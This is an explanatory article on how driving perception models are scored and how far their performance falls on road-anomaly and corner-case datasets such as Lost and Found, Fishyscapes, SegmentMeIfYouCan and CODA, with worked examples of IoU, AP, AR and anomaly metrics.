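# Performance drops of perception models on road-anomaly and corner-case datasets

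## What does a score on a held-out test set measure?

A perception model is a trained model that turns data from cameras or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, into a description of the scene around a vehicle. Automated cars use that description to plan steering and braking, so they may not avoid an object that the model misses. Researchers usually judge perception models on a held-out test set, which is data kept out of training but normally taken from the same source. Since 2016 they have also built datasets of unusual road objects, such as lost cargo, animals and toys. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023) compares sixteen of them. Models that do well on the ordinary test sets score far lower on these datasets, and how to interpret that drop depends on what the ordinary score measures.

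### Boxes, pixels and the closed class list

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class name, such as car or pedestrian, and a confidence between 0 and 1. A semantic segmentation model gives every pixel a class, so a 2048 by 1024 camera image yields about two million labels. Semantic segmentation traces the edge of the road, which boxes cannot do, but it labels adjacent parked cars as a single patch of "car", whereas a detector separates them.

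Both kinds of model choose from a closed list of classes that their developers fixed before training. A detector trained on SODA10M, a large driving dataset, can identify only pedestrians, cyclists, cars, trucks, trams and tricycles. The standard list for segmentation comes from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes recorded by a camera car in 50 cities, most of them German. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) defined 30 classes based on how often each occurred, how much it mattered for applications and how much work it took to annotate. Fine labelling took more than an hour and a half per image. They then left the rarest classes out of the benchmark, so the score covers only the remaining 19. That is sensible if the aim is a stable score, since a class with only a handful of examples gives a noisy one.

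### What a held-out sample can estimate

Suppose a model classifies 90% of 1,000 test items correctly. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what follows from such a number. The score is an average over the test items:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ an input, yᵢ the correct answer, ℓ the measure of error and n the number of items. The test score estimates R(f), the average error the model would make on unlimited data from the same source. For this estimate to be valid, the test data must be independent of the model, which among other things rules out training on them, and the items must be independent draws from one distribution. There must also be enough items. With 1,000 independent items, a measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about two percentage points, and with 100 items about six.

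The second condition needs care with driving data because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. Splitting frames at random puts near-copies of training images into the test set and inflates the score. Cordts and colleagues avoided this by assigning each city in Cityscapes wholly to the training, validation or test set, which contain 2,975, 500 and 1,525 images respectively. They also balanced the three sets by city size, region and time of year. To check the balance, they trained a network on the 500 validation images and scored it on the whole test set and on eight subsets of it. The scores differed by less than 1.5 percentage points, except that the network scored 3.8 points higher on images from the end of the year, which they attributed to softer light on cloudy days.

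The test streets in Cityscapes are new to the model, but the camera, the vehicle, the seasons and the general look of the cities are the same as in training. A good score there is decent evidence about dry-weather driving with that camera in other cities of the region. It is no evidence about snowstorms, because Cordts and colleagues deliberately did not record in heavy rain or snow. Inferring performance in actual use from the test score also requires assuming, as the lecture notes *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) spell out, that inputs in deployment follow the same distribution as the training inputs and that the relation between input and correct output does not change.

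### The metrics, worked through on one street

Nearly all the metrics are based on the overlap between what the model marks and what is really there. For example, if a car fills a box of 100 by 100 pixels and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right, the two boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000. Their intersection over union (IoU) is 8,000/12,000, or 0.67.

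For segmentation, IoU is calculated for each class over the whole test set. For cars, it is the number of pixels correctly labelled "car" divided by the number that are car, that the model called car, or both. Mean IoU is the average over the classes. If road scores 0.95, cars 0.85 and pedestrians 0.60, the mean IoU is 0.80. For unusual objects, it matters that large objects dominate this score. Cordts and colleagues pointed this out and added a second version that gives small instances more weight. It matters more that the score excludes every pixel the annotators marked "void", their label for regions they could not clearly assign, so a model's predictions there do not affect it.

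Detector scores need two more terms. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reported objects that are real. Both depend on how confident a box must be before it counts, and on how much overlap makes a find. Say the detector reports five boxes for the four cars, and an IoU of at least 0.5 makes a find:

| Box | Confidence | IoU with a real car | Precision down to this box | Recall down to this box |
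|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The detector never draws a box around the fourth car. Lowering the confidence threshold step by step traces a curve of precision against recall, and average precision (AP) is the area under that curve, as the survey *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018) describes. Here the AP is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.69. Most driving papers follow the stricter convention of COCO, a large dataset of everyday photographs, which repeats the calculation at ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and averages the results over thresholds and classes. Box 4, drawn 20 pixels off, counts as a correct detection at only four of the ten thresholds, and the AP falls to 0.48.

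Average recall (AR) leaves out precision. It is the highest recall the detector reaches with a fixed number of boxes per image, averaged over the same ten thresholds. In the example, the detector finds three cars at four of the thresholds, two cars at three thresholds, one car at two thresholds and none at the strictest, so its AR is 0.50. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) gives the usual limits as 1, 10 or 100 boxes per image. With a limit of one box, the detector would have an AR of 0.23.

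*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses AR as the main metric for its dataset of unusual road objects, which was assembled from existing driving recordings. It does so because the dataset has labels only for the difficult objects in each image. If a detector also correctly found every ordinary car, many of its detections would count as false alarms and its AP would be low. However, AR does not penalise real false alarms either, so a detector can raise its AR by drawing more boxes.

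Segmentation benchmarks for unknown objects require a different output, an anomaly score for each pixel that should be high where the pixel belongs to no class on the list. In a simplified street scene of 10,000 pixels, a mattress on the road might cover 100. Ranking the pixels from highest to lowest anomaly score might put 60 mattress pixels first, then 495 ordinary pixels, then another 35 mattress pixels, with the last five mattress pixels somewhere below.

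- The area under the precision-recall curve (AuPRC) is computed as for AP, but over pixels. Here it is about 0.65. A model that scored pixels at random would get about 0.01, the share of the image that the mattress covers.
- FPR95 is the share of normal pixels wrongly flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. Here 495 of the 9,900 normal pixels get flagged, so FPR95 is 5%. That sounds small, but it means about five false pixels for every true one.

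*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) uses the area under the precision-recall curve because anomalous pixels are so rare that the more common ROC curve, which plots hits against the rate of false alarms, is unsuitable. It also reports FPR95 because false alarms at high recall matter for safety. Like many papers, it calls the area "average precision", although this has little to do with the AP of an object detector.

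Pixel metrics have the same weakness as mean IoU: a large object can drown out a small one. Add a ball and a toolbox of four pixels each to the street. A model that marks the whole mattress and neither of the small objects has still caught 100 of 108 anomalous pixels. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, therefore also count whole regions. A real region counts as found if its overlap with the predicted regions touching it exceeds a threshold. They adjust the IoU for this purpose, so that one predicted patch covering two neighbouring objects does not lose credit for either. A predicted region counts as a false alarm if too small a share of it lies on anything anomalous. Component-wise F1 then combines the counts:

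F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FN + FP)

TP is the number of regions found, FN the number missed and FP the number of false alarms. If the model marks the mattress well, misses the ball and the toolbox, and also marks a wet patch of road, F1 is 2/(2 + 2 + 1), or 40%. The published figure averages F1 over eleven thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75. It is usually a harsher score than AuPRC, and it is closer to what a driver would care about.

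### An object without a label

Blum and colleagues open their paper with a street scene containing a tiger. They ran DeepLab-v3+, then one of the best segmentation models, on the scene. The model had been trained on classes that did not include animals, and it labelled the tiger "person" with high confidence.

For each pixel, a segmentation model typically computes one raw score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results over all classes. With the 19 Cityscapes classes, suppose a pixel gets 6 for person, 3 for rider and 0 for each of the other 17. The probability of "person" is then 403/(403 + 20 + 17), or 92%. If every score were 10 lower, so that the pixel matched every class badly, the probability would still be 92%, because only the differences between the scores count. The 19 probabilities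 always add up to one, with no share set aside for "none of these". High confidence in "person" therefore means that person scored well above the other 18 classes, and the pixel may still look little like a person.

Chan and colleagues note that segmentation networks tend to be overconfident on objects absent from their training data, so low confidence is not a reliable warning. Sometimes a model does spread its probability over many classes when given such an object, and much research on anomaly detection tries to use this.

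An object detector fails differently because it can leave an object without a box. During training, objects outside the class list usually count as background, as Li and colleagues point out, so the detector learns to ignore them. It may still draw a box with the wrong name if the object resembles something on the list. For driving, a wrong name is probably less serious than a missing box, because a car that takes a tiger for a person will presumably stop, while a car that doesn't detect the tiger may not. Li and colleagues take the same view in their main score on CODA, which counts a detected object whatever class name the detector gives it.

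### Anomaly, obstacle, corner case and domain shift

Papers on unusual road scenes use overlapping terms, and benchmarks with similar names can test different abilities. Chan and colleagues define an anomaly as an object that fits none of the classes in the training data, so a car in a colour the model has never seen is not an anomaly. They define an obstacle as any object on the drivable road, whether or not its class is known. They introduced the obstacle task partly because class boundaries are fuzzy (for example, it is unclear whether a rickshaw counts as a car) and partly because a vehicle needs a clear road whatever class of object is in its way.

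Li and colleagues use two tests for a corner case in CODA. The object must block the vehicle's path or be about to, and it must either belong to a new class or be an unusual instance of a known one. Domain shift is a difference between training and test data in place, camera, weather or road surface, with the classes unchanged. Some invented cases show how the four come apart:

| Case | Anomaly | Obstacle | Corner case (CODA) | Domain shift |
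|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger in the lane ahead | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Tiger behind a fence beside the road | yes | no | no | no |
| Ordinary car stopped in the lane | no | yes | no | no |
| Overturned truck across the lane | no | yes | yes | no |
| Empty street under snow, after training in summer | no | no | no | yes |

*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) classifies corner cases differently, into five levels: pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario. Dead pixels in the camera belong to the pixel level, and a person stepping out from behind a parked trailer belongs to the scenario level. Because domain shift is one of the levels, driving on the left in Britain counts as a corner case for a model trained on the Continent. A rush-hour traffic jam also counts, because it contains familiar objects in unusual numbers.

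In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) object to treating a traffic jam as a corner case. They observe that the automated driving systems BMW and Daimler have on the market operate only in traffic jams, so a jam is the normal case for those systems. They propose defining corner cases by the training data instead of by human intuition. Under their definition, a corner case is an input that, together with its correct label, has a probability close to zero under the data the model was trained on. This covers both new objects (semantic corner cases) and changes that affect the whole image, such as fog (covariate corner cases). Whether an input is a corner case therefore depends on the model. Once a developer adds foggy images to the training set, fog stops being a corner case for that model but remains one for models trained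 without such images.

The definition seems right as an account of why models struggle, but it merges two causes that we need to separate when interpreting a test score. A model can do badly on pictures of strange objects because the objects are strange, or because the pictures come from a different country and camera. To help separate these causes, Chan and colleagues left a set of images taken at night and in extreme weather out of their main experiments because of the domain shift, and marked regions as void in ambiguous cases.

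### The inference in question

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the step from a benchmark score to a wider claim as M ∧ A → I, where a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. For the expected error on more data of the same kind, the assumptions are the three conditions on sampling, and a careful team can largely meet them by the way it builds the test set. Inferring that a detector will perceive well enough on the road because it scores well on a held-out test set requires a further assumption. The score is an average over recorded scenes and a short list of classes, but the inference covers whatever the vehicle meets. It therefore assumes that the road will present the same kinds of scene as the recordings, with the same kinds of object in them and in much the same proportions.

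## What do the road-anomaly and corner-case datasets contain?

Road-anomaly and corner-case datasets need scenes that ordinary recordings rarely contain. To get them, researchers have placed objects on real roads, collected photographs from the web, pasted objects into existing images and searched large archives of driving data. The choice of method affects what a score on the dataset means. Staged scenes show real objects on real roads, but researchers chose the objects. Pasted objects are easy to replace with new ones, but pasting may leave traces that a model can detect. Archive searches turn up things that really appeared in front of a car, though only those the search could find.

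### Lost and Found: staged cargo in front of a stereo camera

Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016), in *Lost and Found*, introduced what they believed to be the first public dataset devoted to small road hazards. They cited a count of 25,000 crashes a year in the United States due to road debris. They drove a car with a stereo camera towards objects such as a pallet, a football, a toy car and a tyre. The camera takes two images from positions 21 cm apart, and the shift between them gives the distance to each point. The 13 locations, which Bogdoll and colleagues place in the greater Stuttgart area, include housing areas, car parks and industrial estates. The team chose places with bumpy roads, distant objects, varied road surfaces and strong changes of light. They recorded 112 sequences and labelled every tenth frame, which gave 2,104 labelled frames.

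The team wanted to test an algorithm that compares small patches of the two grayscale images and decides whether each patch lies flat like a road or rises from it. The algorithm needs no list of classes, so annotators outlined each object on the road finely, marked the free road surface coarsely and left the rest of the scene unlabelled. The team treated objects lower than 5 cm, such as a flat piece of wood, as harmless and left them out of the results.

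Under these rules, a child or a bicycle on the road is an obstacle. This became a problem when later researchers used the dataset to test how well models trained on Cityscapes detect anomalies, because Cityscapes has classes for people and bicycles. Chan and colleagues found that the labels mark children as anomalies but not other people, and that several labels are plainly wrong. They removed the images with children, bicycles or invalid labels, leaving a subset of 1,043 test images that they call LostAndFound-NoKnown.

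A second weakness of Lost and Found is repetition. It has about 19 labelled frames per sequence, and Chan and colleagues show one 18-frame test sequence with several nearly identical frames. The test set comes from only 61 sequences, so the margin of error on a score is closer to what 61 independent items would give than to what a thousand would.

### 37, 42 or 9 object types, and 1,068 or 1,203 test frames

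Sources give different numbers of object types for Lost and Found, probably because they count different things. Pinggera and colleagues give 37, with 28 in the training recordings and nine more that appear only in the test recordings. Bogdoll and colleagues give 42, sorted into groups that include humans and "random non-hazards". The lower figure may leave out some objects that don't count as obstacles, but neither team lists the types that account for the difference.

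Chan and colleagues count nine object types in the test set, and seven after they remove the images of children and bicycles. Removing two kinds of object lowers the count by two, so they seem to have counted broad groups instead of individual objects. It would then be a coincidence that the test recordings also contain nine new objects. Chan and colleagues argue that their own obstacle dataset is more diverse than Lost and Found, partly because it has 31 object types instead of nine. But Pinggera and colleagues count 35 objects in the Lost and Found test set alone, which removes the advantage in object types. The advantage in road surfaces does not depend on this count.

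Sources give two sizes for the test set. Pinggera and colleagues report 1,036 training frames and 1,068 test frames, for the total of 2,104 that most descriptions repeat. The dataset's loader in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, has 1,036 training images and 1,203 test images, a total of 2,239, although the accompanying description still gives 2,104. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, attributes 1,068 to the original paper and 1,203 to the download package. Papers that give 1,203 are therefore counting the released files, which include 135 more test images than the original paper describes. The reason for the difference is unclear.

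None of these sources accounts for the extra images. My best guess is that someone updated the dataset between the paper and the release without updating the documentation, but there is little left to check this against. The uploader of *lost and found*, an unofficial copy on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that the original site is down, and the copy's file list also repeats the figure 2,104. In later papers, results on 1,068 frames and results on 1,203 frames come from slightly different tests.

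### Fishyscapes: pasted objects and hidden test data

Blum and colleagues published only small validation sets, kept the larger test sets hidden and added a third dataset that changes over time. If the organisers published both the ordinary and the anomalous images, a participant could train a model to tell the two sets apart. That model would score well but might still fail on any object outside the published set. Participants submit a program instead of predictions, so the organisers can run it on images created after it was submitted.

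Fishyscapes Static consists of Cityscapes validation images with objects pasted in from Pascal VOC, a general collection of labelled photographs. The objects belong to twelve classes that do not occur in Cityscapes, including cows, sofas, boats and aeroplanes. Their sizes and positions are random, but mammals are more likely to appear in the lower half of the image, and birds and aeroplanes in the upper half. Some images also have synthetic fog, so that a program cannot find the pasted object by comparing the image with the public Cityscapes original. The dataset has 30 public images and 1,000 hidden ones. Cityscapes has only 500 validation images, so each is used about twice on average.

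For Fishyscapes Web, a script searches the web by keyword for recently uploaded pictures with a transparent background, and a person removes only the unsuitable ones, such as those with decorative borders. The team planned a new edition every three months. The March 2019 edition has about as many labelled pixels as Static, which suggests around 1,000 images. For the June edition, they also changed how the objects are pasted in, adding motion blur, depth blur, colour noise and glow. A model's score can therefore change between editions because of the new objects or the better pasting.

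Blum and colleagues skipped the steps that would have needed 3D models of the pasted objects, such as adapting shadows and lighting, and a sheep can end up where no sheep could stand. A model might then detect the editing instead of the sheep. To check for this, they included a third dataset, Fishyscapes Lost & Found, which contains real images. A method that does well on the pasted objects but badly on the real ones has probably learned to detect the editing.

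The Fishyscapes team built Fishyscapes Lost & Found by relabelling part of Lost and Found. The original labels cover only the road and the objects on it, which differ so much in texture that separating them is a poor test of whether a model would confuse an object with a building. The team therefore labelled every pixel as anomaly, Cityscapes class or void. They dropped sequences in which the hazard was a child or a bicycle, thinned out repetitive sequences and removed images without objects. This left 100 public images and 275 hidden ones from separate locations. The download for the *Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation set* (2019) contains less than a megabyte of new annotations, so users still need the original images.

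Researchers disagree on how much the Lost and Found images differ from Cityscapes. Both datasets used the same camera setup, but Blum and colleagues call the street scenery very different, with small residential streets, industrial areas and big car parks. Chan and colleagues see no considerable difference, and *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (Lis and colleagues, 2020) also treats the surroundings as similar to the Cityscapes training data. Lost and Found does look close to Cityscapes when compared with a photograph from an unknown camera on another continent. If the surroundings are similar, the objects themselves would be the main cause of any performance drop.

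### Web photographs: RoadAnomaly and RoadAnomaly21

The RoadAnomaly dataset, introduced in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (Lis et al., 2019), consists of 60 web images of unusual dangers on roads, such as animals and rocks. According to *Standardized Max Logits* (2021), which uses the dataset, the objects vary widely in scale and some of the roads are in poor condition. The images cover a range of places and animals that a research team could not afford to stage. However, the cameras and countries vary along with the objects, so a model's low score may reflect domain shift as well as the novelty of the objects. People also photograph what they notice and find interesting, so the images probably overrepresent large, close objects.

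Chan and colleagues built RoadAnomaly21, the anomaly half of SegmentMeIfYouCan, from this collection. They removed low-quality images and images without a clear road scene, corrected labelling mistakes, added a void class and collected 68 new images. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 test images, so at most 32 of the original 60 remain. Each image shows a different scene, and together they contain 26 types of anomaly. The only anomalies are animals in 59 images and vehicles in 23. The anomalies range in size from 122 to 883,319 pixels, more than a third of an image.

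The labelling rules take the 19 Cityscapes evaluation classes as their reference:

- Anything that fits one of these classes is not an anomaly.
- A region that cannot clearly go into any of them is an anomaly.
- Things that belong to none of the classes but are of no interest on a street, such as mountains, water in the background and street lights, are void and do not count. So are ambiguous cases, for example where the scene looks very different from Cityscapes.

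At least three people reviewed each labelled image. Some judgement remains, for example in counting rickshaws as anomalous vehicles.

The images are public but their labels are not, except for ten extra images that come with labels so that participants can check that their method runs. Participants send in their predictions and the organisers score them. This is less secure than the Fishyscapes arrangement, because a participant could label 100 public images by hand. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the risk that methods will overfit to the benchmark.

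### RoadObstacle21: staged again, on more surfaces

The obstacle part of SegmentMeIfYouCan again uses staged scenes. The team took 222 of its 327 test images themselves in Switzerland and Germany. The other 105 come from the dataset that Lis and colleagues introduced in *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) to cover a wider variety of road surfaces and objects than Lost and Found does. The objects include stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, 31 types in all. Images of the same scene show the obstacle at noticeably different distances.

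The labels cover only the road. Drivable surface is labeled "not obstacle" even where it is wet, cracked or otherwise unusual, so a model loses points for flagging a puddle. Every object visually enclosed by the drivable area is labeled an obstacle. Everything outside the road is void, so a model loses no points for flagging a strange building there.

An obstacle can belong to a known class, but Chan and colleagues chose only objects for RoadObstacle21 that also count as anomalies, so the dataset cannot be used to test whether a model notices, say, a person lying in the lane. They list clear weather, snow and night as conditions in the dataset, but the seven groups of daytime road scenes in their detailed results account for all 327 test images. Night and snowstorm images seem to occur only in the 85 images that they set aside.

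The size of the objects and the area that counts also determine the AuPRC that a model would get by guessing, which is the anomalous share of the counted pixels. The pixel counts of Blum, Chan and their colleagues put that share at:

- about 14% on RoadAnomaly21
- about 2.4% on Fishyscapes Static
- about 0.8% on the Lost and Found test set
- about 0.3% on RoadObstacle21 and on the public part of Fishyscapes Lost & Found

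An AuPRC of 20% is only slightly better than guessing on RoadAnomaly21 but about 65 times better than guessing on RoadObstacle21, so raw scores cannot be compared directly across datasets.

### BDD-Anomaly: searching by existing labels

The easiest way to find unusual objects in an archive is to treat some labelled classes as anomalies. Hendrycks and colleagues created BDD-Anomaly this way from BDD100K, a large set of American driving recordings, in the same paper that introduced the simulated dataset StreetHazards. They separated out the images that contain certain classes, so that a model trained on the remaining images has never seen those classes. The first version used trains and motorcycles. A later version added bicycles and has 810 test images, including some taken in rain, in snow and at night.

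These scenes are real and unstaged, but the objects are ordinary. Cityscapes has classes for all three, so they are anomalies only for models trained on the reduced BDD100K data. Chan and colleagues left the dataset out of their experiments for this reason, and because they found known objects mislabeled as trains or bicycles.

### CODA: searching for what a detector misses

Li and colleagues wanted objects that nobody had labelled. They drew on three sets of driving recordings with both camera and lidar data: KITTI from Germany, nuScenes, from which they used scenes in Singapore, and ONCE from several Chinese cities. ONCE has about a million scenes, too many to look through by hand. They therefore wrote a pipeline that proposes possible corner cases without using any labels:

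1. **Remove the ground.** An algorithm finds the lidar points at ground level and deletes them. This keeps the ground from merging with objects, and it also removes small things such as tin cans and thin branches.
2. **Group the remaining points into objects.** The algorithm compares neighbouring lidar beams, using the angle between the longer beam and the line that joins the two points they hit. Suppose two beams are 0.2 degrees apart and the nearer point is 20 m away. If the other point is 10 cm farther, the angle is about 35 degrees, and the points probably belong to one object. If it is 5 m farther, the angle is below one degree, and they probably belong to two.
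3. **Draw boxes.** The pipeline projects each group onto the camera image and puts a box around it, except for groups that are too small or too far away.
4. **Remove the background.** A DeepLabv3+ segmentation model trained on Cityscapes labels the image. Boxes that mostly cover road, pavement, buildings, walls, fences, poles, vegetation, terrain or sky drop out.
5. **Suppress common objects.** An object detector trained on millions of scenes from a private dataset similar to ONCE looks for cars, pedestrians and other common classes. Any proposal that overlaps enough with one of its detections drops out.

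About a tenth of the ONCE scenes remained after these steps. People then examined these and kept 1,057, or roughly one in a thousand of the original million. Li and colleagues conclude that corner cases are rare in real recordings, which is surely true, but this proportion is not an estimate of how often they occur, because each step can also discard real corner cases. The team notes that stricter thresholds would save labour but lose more corner cases.

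The steps also bias which objects remain, in opposite directions. Step 5 makes CODA harder than a random sample of unusual objects would be. An unusual car stays in only if the detector missed it, because Li and colleagues wanted to keep such hard cases. Similarly, a pushchair, which belongs to a new class, stays in if the detector ignores it but drops out if the detector boxes it as a pedestrian. The ONCE part of CODA therefore leans towards objects that at least one strong detector did not box.

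Steps 1 to 4 remove some of the most dangerous cases. A small or distant object may return too few lidar points to form a group. If the segmentation model mistakes a grey mattress for road, the pipeline discards the mattress as background, even though a corner-case dataset should expose this kind of error. Human checkers could add boxes for missed objects, but only in scenes that the pipeline had already kept.

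KITTI and nuScenes, CODA's other two sources, are much smaller and already have labels for uncommon objects, so the team used those labels as proposals instead. They then selected the scenes by hand, 309 from KITTI and 134 from nuScenes. These scenes contain about a quarter of CODA's 5,937 labelled objects.

To produce the final labels, the team first used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to suggest a class for each object. Annotators then chose the class and corrected the boxes, and two others checked each annotator's work. Objects that nobody could recognise or fit into another class were labelled "misc". The suggestions may slightly favour CLIP and related models in tests on CODA, although human checking should have removed most of that effect.

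The finished CODA dataset has 1,500 scenes and 34 classes. More than 90% of the objects belong to classes missing from SODA10M's list, but most of the objects are traffic facilities such as cones and barriers. Traffic cones are common at roadworks and count as new only because SODA10M has no class for them. CODA thus mixes truly strange objects with common ones that a short class list leaves out, and a detector's difficulty with cones is due more to the missing class than to anything unusual about the road.

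### Later datasets and a comparison

A later extension of CODA has about 10,000 scenes. OpenAD, a newer benchmark for object detection, has 2,000 scenes and labels 206 classes, about six times as many as the original CODA. STU (2025) uses lidar, which measures an object's shape and distance directly, instead of camera images, and labels the points that belong to anomalous objects.

The table compares the camera datasets described above. For Lost and Found, it uses the object count of the dataset's makers.

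| Dataset | Year | Source of the scenes | Size | Object types | Labels | Weather and light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 2016 | real, staged | 2,104 frames (2,239 in the released files) | 37 | public | clear |
| RoadAnomaly | 2019 | real, web | 60 images | animals, rocks and others | public | mixed |
| Fishyscapes Static | 2019 | pasted | 1,030 images | 12 | public for 30 images | as Cityscapes, some synthetic fog |
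| Fishyscapes Web | 2019 | pasted | about 1,000 images per edition | new in each edition | hidden | as Cityscapes |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 2019 | real, staged | 375 images | 7 broad groups | public for 100 images | clear |
| BDD-Anomaly | 2019 | real, archive | 810 test images | 3 | public | clear, rain, snow, night |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 2021 | real, web | 100 images, 10 extra | 26 | public for the 10 extra images | clear, snow |
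| RoadObstacle21 | 2021 | real, staged | 327 images, 30 extra | 31 | public for the 30 extra images | clear, wet, some snow; night and snowstorm in 85 further images |
| CODA | 2022 | real, archive | 1,500 scenes | 34 | public | 75% clear, 22% cloudy, 4% rain; 9% at night |

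## How far do object detectors fall on CODA, and why?

CODA's scenes come from real driving recordings, so anyone can run an ordinary driving detector on them and compare the result with the detector's usual score. Li and colleagues did this when they published the dataset in 2022. Their best detector had an AR of 12.8% on the corner cases, compared with 40.4% on its own test data. The unusual objects are only one of several reasons for the drop.

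### The 2022 experiment

Li and colleagues used detectors trained on three datasets. SODA10M has labels for six classes. BDD100K, the American dataset behind BDD-Anomaly, has a longer list. The third dataset comes from the robotaxi company Waymo, and its labels put all vehicles into a single class. For each dataset, the team tested six detector designs:

- **Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN** first propose regions that may contain an object, then name the object and adjust the box. Cascade R-CNN repeats the adjustment several times.
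- **Cascade R-CNN (Swin)** is the same design with a newer network, a Swin Transformer, for extracting features from the image.
- **RetinaNet** has no proposal stage. It predicts classes and boxes directly at a dense grid of positions.
- **Deformable DETR and Sparse R-CNN** start from a fixed number of learned candidates and refine them into boxes.

The team did not train these detectors on CODA images. They tested each one on held-out data from its own dataset and then on CODA, where the main score pools all classes and ignores the class labels the detector assigns. The table shows three of the eighteen results, including the best and worst on CODA.

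| Detector | Training data | AR on its own test data | AR on CODA | Drop in percentage points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | BDD100K | 40.4 | 12.8 | 27.6 | 68% |
| Cascade R-CNN | SODA10M | 51.6 | 8.3 | 43.3 | 84% |
| Cascade R-CNN (Swin) | Waymo | 49.0 | 5.4 | 43.6 | 89% |

Li and colleagues describe the drops as "30%-50%", measured in percentage points. For example, their 43.3% decrease for Cascade R-CNN is a fall in recall from 51.6% to 8.3%. The detector therefore keeps about a sixth of its recall, not the more than half that a 43.3% relative drop would leave. Across all eighteen detectors, recall falls by 28 to 45 points, a relative drop of 68% to 89%.

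The AR also depends on how tightly the boxes must fit and on the size of the object. At the loosest of the ten overlap thresholds, RetinaNet trained on SODA10M finds 25.2% of the corner cases, about twice its AR of 11.9%. A loose box around a barrier is probably good enough for a car that has to stop, so 25.2% may be the fairer figure for that purpose, though the detector still misses about three out of four objects. In the supplement by Li and colleagues, RetinaNet trained on BDD100K has an AR of 21.0% on large objects and 4.1% on small ones.

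### Why recall, and what the number of boxes does to it

Because CODA's labels cover only the corner cases, AP can rank a worse detector above a better one. Suppose a street contains 20 ordinary cars and pedestrians and four traffic cones in the lane, and only the cones have labels. A flawless detector draws 24 boxes, and 20 of them count as false alarms. If it gives the cars and pedestrians higher confidence scores than the cones, its AP is at most 4/24, or about 17%. A detector that finds one cone and nothing else has an AP of 25%. AR ranks the two correctly, with 100% for the flawless detector and 25% for the other.

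Recall also penalises a detector for objects it misses completely, unlike some popular metrics. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), which proposes a benchmark for detecting unknown objects, criticises the field's reliance on FPR95 and the area under the ROC curve for this reason. Both measure how well a confidence score separates boxes around known objects from boxes around unknown ones. They leave out any unknown object that the detector draws no box around, so a detector could miss every unknown object and still get a good score.

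AR does not penalize extra boxes. Among the SODA10M detectors, RetinaNet drew 86 boxes per image on average and Cascade R-CNN drew 21. RetinaNet also has the higher AR on CODA, at 11.9% against 8.3%. When each detector may submit only its ten most confident boxes, their scores are nearly equal, at 5.4% and 5.5%. Li and colleagues conclude that RetinaNet's advantage may come from the number of its boxes. A vehicle could not brake for 86 boxes in every image, so its planning software would have to discard most of them, which would remove much of that advantage.

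The ten-box score is also flawed because ordinary cars can fill the ten places. CODA has about four corner cases per scene, but a detector that is rightly confident about ten cars has no place left for a dog. The effect is extreme with a limit of one box, where no detector scores above 0.6% on CODA, although a perfect choice of box would give about 25%. Neither score measures what a detector would report at the confidence threshold of a real vehicle.

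### A better standard score and a worse one on CODA

The number of boxes probably also explains the oddest pattern in the results. Among the six detectors trained on Waymo data, the order by AR on CODA is exactly the reverse of the order by AP on Waymo's own validation data:

| Detector trained on Waymo | AP on Waymo | AR on Waymo | AR on CODA | AR on CODA, ten boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN (Swin) | 44.2 | 49.0 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
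| Cascade R-CNN | 42.6 | 48.1 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 40.9 | 47.0 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Deformable DETR | 40.4 | 49.8 | 7.3 | 3.6 |
| RetinaNet | 39.7 | 47.7 | 8.4 | 5.1 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 38.8 | 49.8 | 10.1 | 4.7 |

The evidence for this reversal is limited, since there are only six detectors, three of them closely related, and the other two groups do not show it. When only ten boxes are counted, the detectors score similarly and the reversed order disappears, so the differences in the main score come largely from low-confidence boxes. Detectors with a high AP may have learned to give unlisted objects so little confidence that no box remains, which would reduce both false alarms on Waymo's data and recall on CODA. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues give box counts only for detectors trained on SODA10M.

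A weaker pattern does hold in all three groups: the detector with the best standard AP never has the best AR on CODA. Choosing by standard AP would have meant picking Cascade R-CNN (Swin) each time, and it ranked third at best on CODA.

### Classes that the detectors never learned

More than 90% of the objects in CODA belong to classes missing from SODA10M's list. A detector that perfectly boxed every object in the listed classes and nothing else would therefore score less than 10%, so the class lists alone explain most of the drop from 51.6% to 8.3%. RetinaNet's 11.9% exceeds this limit, so it must have boxed some unlisted objects with the wrong class labels, which the main score counts as correct detections.

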